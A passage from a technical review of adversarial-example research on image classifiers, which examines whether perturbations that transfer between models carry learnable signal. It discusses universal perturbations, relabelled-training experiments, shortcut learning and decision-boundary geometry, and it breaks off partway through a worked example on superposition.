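Nakkiran's toy task with black and white images shows how such blind spots could arise. Brightness is the only useful pattern in these images, and it is robust, so in Nakkiran's view the data contain no non-robust features under any reasonable definition.

A ResNet-18 trained for one pass through the data was robust, and it became easy to fool only after further training made it fit the wrong labels too.

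The wrong labels cause this because a white image labelled "black" differs by at most 0.2 per pixel from thousands of white images labelled "white", so a network that fits all of them has to change its output over a short distance. The effect also depends on pixel noise. Without it, the wrongly labelled images would be identical to correctly labelled ones, and no network could fit both.

Perturbations built not to transfer can't carry any signal about the task. The changes that fool the network are tiny and leave a white square white, so a new model trained with flipped labels would learn the reverse of the correct rule.

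There is a rough parallel in photographs, though they may not behave like the squares. *Multi-attacks* (2023) searches for a single perturbation that makes a model assign many images to many chosen classes at once. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels was easier to fool this way than one trained with the real labels. Nothing the network could learn from the shuffled labels would generalise, so memorising them must have made it more vulnerable. But this is a far more extreme case than a few wrong labels, and it doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's vulnerability comes from overfitting.

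### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Crawford's random-label result shows that perturbations can fail to transfer and also lack signal, but not that every perturbation that fails to transfer lacks signal. A targeted attack counts as a failure whether the target model gives the correct answer or a wrong answer other than the one the attacker chose.

In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) counted these outcomes separately. They call it a "same mistake" when the target model gives the same wrong class as the source model, and a "different mistake" when it gives another wrong class. In one test, they used a ResNet-18 to make targeted perturbations of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ2 limit of 1, and ran the perturbed images through a VGG-16. They repeated the attack with a DenseNet-121 as the source model.

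| Outcome | ResNet-18 only | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 correct | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same mistake | 426 | 842 |

With ResNet-18 as the only source, 63% of VGG-16's mistakes were the same as ResNet-18's. If VGG-16 had picked among the nine wrong classes at random, the figure would have been about 11%. The perturbations therefore pushed both models towards a particular class, as the shared-features argument predicts. When Waseda and colleagues varied the target model, the share of images that fooled it and the share of same mistakes rose and fell together, with a correlation above 0.99.

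Adding DenseNet-121 as a source raised the share of same mistakes to 80%. Waseda and colleagues think this is because the attack had to use patterns that more models share. They also report that different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, but as a share of the images that fooled ResNet-18 they rose from 5.5% to 7.2%.

Even two models with the same architecture and starting weights sometimes made different mistakes. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, one-step targeted attacks caused this about 20% of the time. Larger perturbations increased the number of same mistakes but didn't reduce the number of different ones.

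When a perturbation causes two models to make different mistakes, their wrong answers can still be related. Waseda and colleagues trained models to distinguish 100 aircraft variants. When untargeted one-step attacks led two models to different wrong answers, the answers were often variants from the same manufacturer. Such a perturbation may carry signal that both models respond to, even though an exact comparison of classes would count the answers as a mismatch.

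### One perturbation with signal about two classes

Waseda and colleagues suggest that models make different mistakes on the same perturbed image when the perturbation contains useful patterns from more than one class and the models weight them differently. To test whether this is possible, they computed perturbations that pushed one model towards one random class and a second model towards another. On CIFAR-10, more than 90% of the perturbations succeeded on both models. They then trained new models on the perturbed images, labelled with either the first model's target class or the second's.

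| Attacked models | Class used as label | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | the first's | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | the second's | 59.2% | 58.9% |

Except for the 10.2%, every score is far above guessing, so new models learned about two different classes from the same perturbations. The new VGG-16 in the top row is the most informative case. The attacked VGG-16 had given a different class for about 95% of these images, so by the targeted standard the perturbations had failed to transfer to it from ResNet-18. A new VGG-16 trained on ResNet-18's class labels still scored 53.9%. A perturbation that fails targeted transfer to one model may therefore still carry signal, even signal that the same architecture can learn.

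The result also depends on which model is trained. From the same images and labels, a new ResNet-18 learned nothing (it scored 10.2%), while a new VGG-16 scored 71.0%.

The scores probably overstate the non-robust signal, because random labels allow robust features to leak and the size limit was twice the one Ilyas and colleagues used. The attack deliberately put two classes into each perturbation, so the experiment doesn't show that different mistakes usually arise this way. Waseda and colleagues call it a possible explanation.

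They also proved that useful patterns can fool one model and not another. In their example, each input has 1,000 features that are weakly correlated with a label of +1 or −1. Model A gives the features weights of 1 to 1,000, in order, and model B uses the same weights in reverse. With an average shift of 0.11 towards the correct label in each feature, both models are over 99% accurate.

The perturbation moves the first 500 features by 0.22 towards the wrong label, which reverses their average. B relies mostly on those features, so its accuracy falls below 10%, while A's stays above 90%. Every changed feature is useful, so the perturbation carries signal despite its poor transfer. In this graded version of coordinate 2, A and B use the same patterns to different degrees. However, Waseda and colleagues chose the 500 features by hand. An ordinary ℓ∞ attack on B with the same limit would move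 all 1,000 features and fool both models.

### Why did only some of the signal disappear?

The two-class attack has nearly the same loss as Nakkiran's, except that it uses one other model instead of several and a second wrong class instead of the correct one. Yet with random labels, most of its perturbations gave new models scores above 50%, while Crawford and colleagues got 11.3% from perturbations built not to transfer.

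The number of other models may explain part of this. A single model probably misses many useful patterns that other models learn, and an attack can use those patterns without affecting that model. Several models together will respond to most useful patterns, so an attack that must not affect any of those models is left mainly with oddities of the source model. If so, patterns like coordinate 2 are common when we compare two models but rare when we compare one model with a group.

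The choice of class could also matter. The two-class attack can add strong patterns of the first class if the second model responds even more strongly to those of the second class. Repeating Nakkiran's attack with one, two, five and ten other models, always with random labels, would help separate these explanations.

### Which models does it fail to fool?

A perturbation built not to fool one group of models might still fool others. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a similar loss to attack some models and protect others of different architectures. Their attacks were untargeted and large, up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. On CIFAR-10, ordinary attacks on a ResNet-50 also fooled a VGG-16 74.8% of the time. The table shows how far this rate fell when the loss included the VGG-16 itself or a stand-in for it. In every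 case the attack still fooled the ResNet-50 more than 99% of the time.

| Model protected in the loss | VGG-16 fooled |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| The VGG-16 itself | 1.2% |
| A retrained copy of it | 5.8% |
| VGG-19 | 30.7% |
| VGG-11 | 41.8% |
| VGG-11 and VGG-19 | 20.0% |

The retrained copy wasn't independent, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues had reset only the last layer of the original before training it further. The related architectures gave much weaker protection. Two of them worked better than one, which fits the idea that a larger group responds to more of the shared patterns. On ImageNet, protecting both VGG-11 and VGG-19 only reduced the rate for VGG-16 from 50.3% to 32.9%.

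In another test, the attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 98.3% of the time but an ordinary one only 0.05% of the time. Without the protective term, it fooled the ordinary model 18.3% of the time. The attack may have kept the ordinary model's predictions correct by adding evidence for the correct class that the robust model ignores, the same complication as in Nakkiran's experiment.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from a perturbation alone, whether it would fool both of two models, only one, or neither. A single classifier for all image classes was right 75% to 79% of the time, and separate classifiers for each class were right 91% to 92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Perturbations that transfer therefore differ recognisably from those that don't, but the difference could reflect shared useful patterns, shared useless ones or the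 strength of the perturbation.

Nakkiran measured transfer only between ResNet-18s, so the perturbations that carried no signal might still fool a VGG model. If they reliably did, they would be like coordinate 3, a useless pattern that two models share.

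## Do universal perturbations carry less signal, and do they transfer less?

Park and colleagues found that new models learn less from universal perturbations than from standard ones. In a direct comparison, they also found that universal perturbations transfer less. The idea that transferable perturbations carry less signal probably comes from combining the first result with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that universal perturbations often fool other networks.

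### One perturbation, six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each universal perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images. They went through the images one at a time, and if the current perturbation didn't change the network's answer on an image, they found the smallest extra change that would, added it to the perturbation and brought the total back within the size limit. They repeated this over the whole set until the perturbation changed enough of the answers.

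Each of six networks had its own perturbation, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table shows how often each perturbation changed the answers of its own network and of the other five on 50,000 images not used to make it.

| Source | Own network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
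| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The average over the 30 pairs of different networks is 52%. Chance explains little of this, since random vectors changed only 10% of CaffeNet's answers in a related test with an ℓ2 limit.

The smallest changes that fool CaffeNet on different images have strongly related directions. A random vector built from the 100 most important directions changed 38% of CaffeNet's answers on new images, nearly four times as many as an unrestricted random vector of the same size. These shared weak directions explain why one perturbation can fool a network on many images, but they don't explain transfer, which requires other networks to have the same weak directions.

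The experiment also didn't compare universal perturbations with standard ones, so it showed that universal perturbations transfer, but not that they transfer better.

### New models learn less from universal perturbations

Park and colleagues set up their comparison so that universality would be the only intended difference. They used targeted PGD for both kinds of perturbation, searching within the size limit for the δ that minimises

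average over the base set of L( f(x + δ), t )

where f is the source model, t is the target class and the base set is a collection of K images. When K is 1, this is an ordinary targeted attack. When K is large, δ has to work on many images at once and becomes universal.

They then ran the relabelled-training test with random labels, using a ResNet-18 for both the source model and the new model. Most of their experiments used ImageNet-M10, which has ten classes, each combining six ImageNet classes. Because these classes are equal in size, unlike those in Restricted ImageNet, guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

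| Dataset and size limit | Standard | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ2, ε = 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The universal scores are 13 to 17 points above guessing, and the standard scores are 54 to 69 points above it. Park and colleagues tried several training settings for each set and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which inflates all six scores somewhat. But they did this for both kinds of perturbation, and it can't explain a gap of 40 to 50 points. For comparison, a ResNet-18 with random weights in every layer but the last can score over 30%.

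### Universal perturbations also transferred less

The transfer test took perturbations made on a ResNet-18 and applied them to a VGG-16 and to another ResNet-18 with a different random start. It excluded images that already belonged to the target class and images on which the attack had failed on the source model. A perturbation counted as transferring if the new model predicted the target class. Standard perturbations transferred more often than universal ones to both models, for all ten target classes.

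The comparison excluded images on which the perturbation failed to fool the source model. This probably favoured the universal perturbations, which fooled the source model on only some of the images, while the standard ones fooled it on all of them. The universal perturbations still transferred less.

Attack strength may have had the opposite effect. An attack on a single image can raise the source model's score for the target class far more than it needs to succeed, while a universal perturbation may only just succeed on many images. Su and colleagues found that a larger margin on the source model can improve transfer, so some of the gap may be due to attack strength rather than the patterns themselves.

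Signal and transfer therefore both fell here, as in Nakkiran's experiment. Park and colleagues took the transfer result as further evidence that universal perturbations rely less on shared non-robust features, but this assumes that transfer comes from such features, which is the point in dispute.

### From one image to 256

Park and colleagues also repeated the relabelled-training test with base sets of intermediate size:

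| Images in the base set (K) | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

Requiring a perturbation to work on one extra image lowers the score by 17 points. The score then stays about the same up to eight images and drops sharply at 16. The small rise between two and four images is probably noise, so the exact shape of the decline isn't reliable, but the overall fall is far too large to be due to chance.

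As K grew, people found it easier to recognise the target class in the perturbations, but only from about 64 images upwards, when most of the signal had already gone.

The variety of the images mattered much less than their number. The score was 23.2% when the base set contained images from all the classes, 23.9% when it contained only one class, such as dogs, and 27.1% when it contained only one of the original ImageNet classes, such as a breed of terrier. A perturbation that only has to work on one breed of terrier is much less universal than one that has to work on every class, yet new models learned little more from it.

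Measuring transfer at each value of K would have made this series a much better test of the title's question, because its seven sets of perturbations share the same source and size limit.

### Was the comparison fair?

Universal perturbations of this size fail on some images, and a training set full of failed attacks would give a low score for that reason alone. Park and colleagues therefore kept only the images on which the source model predicted the target class. They reduced the standard set to the same number of images and made sure the original labels did not predict the new ones.

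It is harder to make universal perturbations as varied as standard ones. A standard perturbation is different for every image, but computing a separate universal perturbation for each image would have taken too long, so the experiment used one for each batch. Using a larger number of distinct perturbations raised the score only marginally, and making them look more varied also helped little. This control is limited because universal perturbations for the same class tend to look alike, however many are computed. When Park and colleagues added a penalty meant to make them differ, the same patterns mostly appeared in new positions. A source model trained on the 60 original classes did produce clear variety, with different patterns for different kinds of bird.

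Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described universal perturbations as diverse. They compared five perturbations for one network and found that no two had a normalised inner product above 0.1 (identical directions would give 1 and unrelated ones 0). Park and colleagues doubt that the inner product is the right measure of diversity. Two perturbations with the same faint bird's head in opposite corners have an inner product of about zero, but a network that detects heads anywhere will respond to both in much the same way.

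A perturbation for several images has to share its permitted size between them, which can't explain the drop in score between one image and two but may contribute to the later drops. When Park and colleagues halved the limit for standard perturbations from 6 to 3, the score was 76.6%, slightly above the 74.5% at full size and well above the 57.1% for two images. Halving was a strict test, because two changes at right angles to each other can each have a size of 4.2 within a limit of 6. However, the same limit allows only 0.375 each for 256 changes at right angles, and the test didn't cover perturbations that small.

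### How much of the remaining signal is non-robust?

These scores are so low that robust feature leakage could in principle explain everything new models learned from the universal perturbations. Park and colleagues checked this on ImageNet-M10 with the ℓ∞ limit, where the score with random labels was 26.5%.

With shifted labels, the score was up to 19.1%, which is coincidentally also the score for K = 256. They compared the shifted-label score with 10% for guessing, but the right baseline for shifted labels is close to zero, so the evidence for some non-robust signal is stronger than that comparison suggests.

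In a second check, they took networks already trained on correctly labelled images and froze every layer except the last. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen layers' outputs, using the images with universal perturbations and random labels.

| Network supplying the features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 36.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, different random start | 35.0% |
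| Ordinary VGG-16 | 26.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 22.3% |

The last row is close to 26.5%, which suggests that robust features could supply a large part of the score with random labels. This makes the result with shifted labels more reliable. Park and colleagues claim only that leakage can't account for all of the signal.

The first two rows are both well above the 26.5% that a new network reached when it trained from scratch. The fixed networks had a large advantage, since they had already learned to separate the ten classes and the linear classifier only had to learn which label went with each. But it learned this from universal perturbations alone, so the perturbations must contain some information about the classes that a new network doesn't learn from them on its own.

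### Why would a more recognisable pattern help less?

This result may seem surprising, because universal perturbations look much more like their target classes. Park and colleagues magnified them and found shapes resembling dogs' heads, birds and the outlines of cars. They also cut 64 random patches out of a perturbation and tested each one on its own. The patches that most often produced the target class were the ones a person could most easily identify with it.

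Universal perturbations also survive being moved. When Park and colleagues shifted standard perturbations by more than eight pixels, the success rate fell to the 10% expected by chance, but shifted universal perturbations kept working much of the time. They sketched an argument for why this should be so, in which T is a shift of the whole picture:

1. If x is an ordinary photograph, the shifted photograph T(x) is one too, so a universal perturbation δ should fool the model on T(x) + δ.
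2. The model should give about the same answer when the whole perturbed picture moves back, which turns it into x + T⁻¹(δ).
3. The shifted perturbation T⁻¹(δ) therefore fools the model on x.

The first step fails for a standard perturbation, which only has to work on x.

The same requirement may explain why new models learn less from universal perturbations. A universal perturbation has to work on any photograph, so it can't make use of what is already in a particular one. A standard perturbation can make a dog's muzzle slightly more like a beak in one picture and a patch of background slightly more like sky in another. Across thousands of images, standard perturbations would give a new model many different hints of "bird", some of which would also help on photographs of real birds. Universal perturbations would mostly give it the same faint head. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that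 a perturbation for several images has to interact with different non-robust features in each.

This is plausible but untested. Kumano and colleagues' first proof uses simple networks in which all perturbations towards a class are identical, so there could be no gap between standard and universal perturbations.

### Strong features in one network

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that universal perturbations contain strong features of their own and that the photographs act as noise. This sounds like the reverse of Park's conclusion.

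They gave a VGG-19 three inputs: a photograph, a perturbation on its own, and the sum of the two. They recorded the raw scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes for each input and checked whether the scores for the sum better matched those for the photograph or those for the perturbation. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation and were almost unrelated to those for the photograph. With a standard perturbation, the scores for the sum were closer to those for the photograph. The standard perturbation seemed to mean little to the network on its own and worked only in combination with its image.

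If photographs are background noise, it shouldn't matter much which ones an attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted universal perturbations for ImageNet models from three unrelated collections of photographs. These perturbations worked nearly as well as those computed from ImageNet itself.

These results measure how strongly one network responds to a pattern, so they are compatible with the low scores in the relabelled-training test. A network can respond strongly to a pattern that seldom occurs in photographs of sea lions, in which case a new model gains little from learning it. A standard perturbation that means nothing on its own can also carry signal, because in the relabelled-training test the new model always trains on the perturbation and an image together.

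A feature that is strong in one network is often weak in another. Zhang and colleagues also compared how different networks respond to universal perturbations. The correlation was about 0.5 between VGG-16 and VGG-19, but ranged from −0.11 to 0.36 for all other pairs.

### Is the repeated pattern a shortcut?

The low scores may also depend little on how much signal the perturbations contain. A new model that fits its training set by detecting one repeated pattern per class may learn nothing else, and would then fail on ordinary photographs, which don't have the pattern.

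The best evidence that networks behave this way comes from research on protecting photographs from unauthorised use, which adds perturbations to correctly labelled images so that a model trained on them fails on ordinary ones. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared noise made separately for each CIFAR-10 image with noise shared by all the images in a class. Random and adversarial noise both did little harm when made for each image. When a whole class shared the noise, both kinds stopped the network from learning much that was useful, especially after the fifteenth pass through the data. Huang and colleagues explained that shared noise correlates directly with the label, so the network can reduce its training error just by learning the noise.

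Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, ran a comparison that is closer to the question here. Some of their perturbations were helpful ones, which lower the source model's loss on the correct class and so strengthen the evidence for the right answer. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images, with all the labels correct, had these scores on ordinary test images:

| Perturbation added (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255) | Test accuracy |
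|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| Helpful, separate for each image | 61.4% |
| Helpful, shared by each class | 13.6% |
| Random, shared by each class | 10.1% |

Both helpful perturbations push towards the correct class, and the model can still learn from the photographs themselves. Sharing the perturbation across a class nevertheless lowered the score from 61% to 14%. Shared random noise, which contains no information about the classes, had almost the same effect. The network evidently relied on a faint repeated pattern more than on anything visible in the photographs. Universal perturbations could therefore contain a good deal of signal and still score low in the relabelled-training test.

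The preference may depend on the architecture. In a version of the experiment with an ℓ2 limit, Tao and colleagues found that shared random noise disrupted several kinds of network but not a DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 would therefore be a good new model for repeating Park's test.

It is less clear what makes a pattern a shortcut. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, proposed that such perturbations work because a linear model can separate them by class. They supported this by building artificial linearly separable perturbations and showing that these were just as disruptive. But they also found that a linear model could sort targeted adversarial perturbations, made separately for each image, by class with 100% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for the images themselves. Standard perturbations therefore also seem to contain an easy rule, yet new models still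 learn a lot from them. Linear separability can't be the whole difference between standard and universal perturbations, though exact repetition might be.

Standard perturbations can also ruin a training set, but they do so because they carry so much signal. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) proposed that a network trained on dog photographs perturbed towards "cat", but still labelled "dog", learns to associate cat features with the label "dog". This is essentially the relabelled-training test with the class names swapped. A low score on ordinary images is then a sign that the network learned from the perturbations.

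A network with a low score may still have learned something useful from its training images. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained networks on such protected datasets, then refitted only the last layer on 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A network trained with shared random noise reached 66.8% at its best point in training, compared with 36.0% for a network with random weights. It had learned useful features in the first few passes through the data, before it came to rely on the noise. A network trained with one kind of shared noise designed to minimise the training error reached only 34.1%, so its low score before refitting did reflect a lack of useful features. The useful features presumably came from correctly labelled photographs, which Park's new models didn't have, but refitting those models' last layers would still show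 whether they had learned more than a score of 23% suggests.

The linear classifiers support the shortcut explanation of Park's result, since they learned more from the universal perturbations than new networks did, but several details count against it. Park and colleagues used random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes during training, so a new model couldn't just memorise pixel values. Their universal set contained a new perturbation for each batch instead of ten fixed patterns, and adding more made little difference. The series for K is the strongest objection. With one perturbation for every 16 images, a training set of this size would contain thousands of perturbations, yet the score had already fallen to 34%. With one for every two images, there is hardly any repetition to exploit, but the score was still 17 points below the one for standard perturbations.

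Shortcuts probably lower the score for fully universal perturbations, but they probably don't explain the first part of the decline. "New models learn less from universal perturbations" is a safer description of the finding than "universal perturbations contain less signal".

### Why the two results on transfer differ

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described universal perturbations as transferring very well, while Park and colleagues found that they transfer poorly. The main difference is that Moosavi-Dezfooli's group counted any change in the target model's answer as a success, whereas Park's group required one particular wrong class.

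Zhang and colleagues measured both for the same universal perturbations, which they had aimed at "sea lion":

| Source and target | Target fooled in any way | Target answers "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 to VGG-16 | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| VGG-16 to VGG-19 | 83.0% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | 55.1% | 1.6% |
| GoogLeNet to AlexNet | 53.3% | 0.02% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 36.7% | 0.01% |

Outside the VGG pair, the share of images misclassified (middle column) ranged from 35% to 60%, but the targeted rate stayed below 2%. The first figure may include some mistakes the model would have made without the perturbation. Nearly all the transferred errors were what Waseda calls "different mistakes". For example, a perturbation that makes GoogLeNet classify images as sea lions also causes errors in AlexNet, but AlexNet rarely labels those images as sea lions.

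The other difference is that the 52% average is an absolute rate, while Park and colleagues compared universal perturbations with standard ones. They made that comparison only for targeted attacks, and the ranking could be different for untargeted ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, plain iterative perturbations from a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time with a limit of 16/255. The universal perturbation from ResNet-152 changed 47.0% of VGG-16's answers with a smaller limit of 10/255. This is only a hint, because the networks and the ways of counting differ. But a perturbation that has to work on thousands of images can't overfit to any one of them, and that might also help it transfer to other networks.

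The finding that universal perturbations transfer less should therefore be limited to targeted attacks made with plain PGD. For untargeted attacks, universal perturbations may still transfer better while new models learn less from them, as the title suggests.

### Universal perturbations that transfer widely

Newer methods have also changed the results for targeted attacks. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, computed targeted universal perturbations using only CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions. They adjusted each perturbation so that the change it made to CLIP's representation of each photograph matched the difference between CLIP's representations of the text for the original and target classes. They also randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and partly covered the images to keep the perturbation from depending on exact details.

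They tested the result on ImageNet models with "hen" as the target class and compared it with attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. The best of those attacks averaged only 11.2% with CLIP as its source, so the table gives its results with a ResNet-50 instead.

| Target models | Best attack on single images, from ResNet-50 | Universal, from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 94.5% | 80.1% |
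| ResNet | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| VGG | 78.6% | 65.8% |
| ShuffleNet | 58.4% | 75.4% |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 26.5% | 63.4% |
| Average of seven families | 65.3% | 69.7% |

The universal perturbation has the higher average, the opposite of what Park and colleagues found. However, it did worse on the three families closest to ResNet-50, and most of its lead came from transformers. The CLIP model was itself a transformer trained on a very wide range of images, so the choice of source model probably matters at least as much as universality. Xu and colleagues also used a perturbation limit of 32/255, four times the limit in Park's ℓ∞ experiments. On CIFAR-10, their average success rate fell from 96.3% at that limit to 71.1% at 16/255.

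Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, increased the number of source models instead. They computed untargeted universal perturbations with a limit of 12/255 on collections of CLIP models, choosing at each step the models hardest to fool. They tested the perturbations on nine other CLIP models and eight image datasets, and measured success as the share of the original accuracy lost. The average success rate was 48.4% with one source model, 69.2% with 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64.

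The perturbations also became clearer to people as the success rate rose. Many looked like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless text, but the CLIP models associated them with unrelated things, such as cheese. The features that people recognise are therefore apparently not the ones that fool the models. The patterns depend on the training data, since perturbations made on models trained with satellite and aerial photographs looked like such photographs.

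These success rates don't show whether the perturbations carry much signal, since the patterns the models share could be useless, like coordinate 3. The collections of 1, 16, 32 and 64 source models would make a good test. Targeted versions of these perturbations would all be universal and the same size, and would differ mainly in how well they transfer. If transfer comes from shared useful features, a new model's score in the relabelled-training test should rise with the number of source models.

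## Can models share a weakness that carries no useful signal?

In the four-coordinate example, lowering coordinate 3 fools both models although the coordinate is pure noise. The strongest argument that real networks share such weaknesses starts from their decision boundaries, the places in the space of possible images where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. If two models have nearly the same boundaries, a perturbation that moves an image across one model's boundary will usually move it across the other's, even if the perturbation carries no useful signal.

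### Twenty-five shared directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count the directions in which two models are vulnerable. For each MNIST digit, they looked for the largest set of successful perturbations at right angles to one another.

A small step along the gradient raises the loss fastest, but their method uses the fact that a step of the same size at an angle to the gradient still achieves some fraction α of that increase. At most 1/α² directions at right angles to one another can each achieve this fraction. If a seventh of the full increase is enough to fool the model, for example, up to 49 such perturbations can each fool it. So when a step along the gradient is much larger than it needs to be, steps of the same size in many other directions can also work.

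With an ℓ2 limit of 5, they found an average of 44 directions that fooled a small fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The limit was large enough to change every pixel by nearly a fifth of its full range.

The figure of 25 applies only to that pair of networks. For two convolutional networks, there were on average 15 directions on the source, of which only about two transferred.

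Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far each digit was from the boundaries of three kinds of model: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. They measured the distance towards the nearest digit of another class, along an adversarial perturbation, and towards a random input. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either one. Between two neural networks, the average gap in the adversarial direction was 0.32 and the source model's boundary was 1.64 from the digit, so a perturbation of size 5 goes well past both boundaries.

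The random directions are the best evidence for the geometric view, because a random direction has no particular connection with any class. But the closeness of the boundaries still needs an explanation. Two models might have close boundaries because they learned the same useful features, and on a task as simple as MNIST they probably did.

### A perturbation made without a model

In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues made perturbations without a source model. They took the difference between the average "3" and the average "7" in MNIST, and shifted every image by 4 along that line, away from its own class.

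| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They also proved that a model will misclassify some of the shifted images if its internal representation roughly preserves the direction between the class averages and its final weights point far enough along that direction. The first three models met this condition. The convolutional network didn't, but it still misclassified 24% of the shifted images.

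This geometric explanation of transfer is also an example of shared useful features, because the difference between two class averages is one of the simplest patterns that separates the classes. A new model trained on randomly relabelled digits, each shifted towards its new label, should learn to tell which average a digit is closer to, and that would help it classify ordinary 3s and 7s.

### Two fragile models with no transfer

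Tramèr and colleagues then showed that two models can both be accurate and fragile without sharing any weakness. They altered two pixels at the centre of each image of a 3 or a 7, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative on its own. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product gives the class perfectly.

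Before the change, perturbations transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, the linear one with ordinary gradient perturbations and the quadratic one with sign changes to the centre pixels. Neither attack transferred, and fooling both models required combining them.

Both attacks target patterns that predict the class, so the example resembles coordinate 2, which is useful but not shared. It shows that transfer can fail even when the signal is present. It doesn't show that transfer can succeed without signal. For that, we need a reason why models would share something useless.

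### How packed features interfere

The best-developed candidate is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs if few features are active at once. But an attacker can nudge many features together so that the small overlaps add up.

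Stevinson and colleagues studied this in a synthetic task where they knew what every input number meant. Each input consists of several groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct answer is the class whose group has the largest sum. The network passes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. After an attack, they could add up the groups again to check that the correct answer hadn't changed.

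The best attack on such a network follows from its weights:

1. The network turns an input x into h = Wₑx, where Wₑ is a table of weights called the encoder. The score for class c is w_c·h, where w_c is the direction along which the network reads that class.
2. To change the answer from class j to class k, the attacker has to raise the difference between their scores, (w_k − w_j)·h.
3. A perturbation δ changes h by Wₑδ, so it changes the difference by (w_k − w_j)·Wₑδ. This equals δ·Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j), where Wₑᵀ is the encoder with its rows and columns swapped.
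4. For a fixed ℓ2 size, a dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way.

The best perturbation is therefore

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Each input number changes in proportion to how much its direction in the layer overlaps with w_k − w_j. An input number that is evidence for a third class also changes if its direction overlaps with w_k − w_j, even though it has no bearing on whether j or k has the larger sum.

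PGD finds almost exactly this perturbation. The average similarity was 0.97 (where 1 means identical directions) with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random perturbations. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to be at right angles to all the others, attacks between other classes did not change its inputs.

The formula also explains transfer. Suppose a second model has the same directions as the first, except that a rotation Q has turned them all. Its best perturbation is

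(QWₑ)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

QᵀQ cancels because a rotation preserves every length and angle. The same perturbation is therefore the best attack on both models, even though they may look quite different internally.

### Three classes in two dimensions

A small example, adapted from Stevinson and colleagues, shows what the formula does. It has three classes with one input number each, and each model reads a class along the same direction in which it stores the evidence for that class.

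| Model | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| D | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| E | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

Model D is model C rotated by 90 degrees. Model E matches C except that class 3 points in the opposite direction, and no rotation turns C into E.

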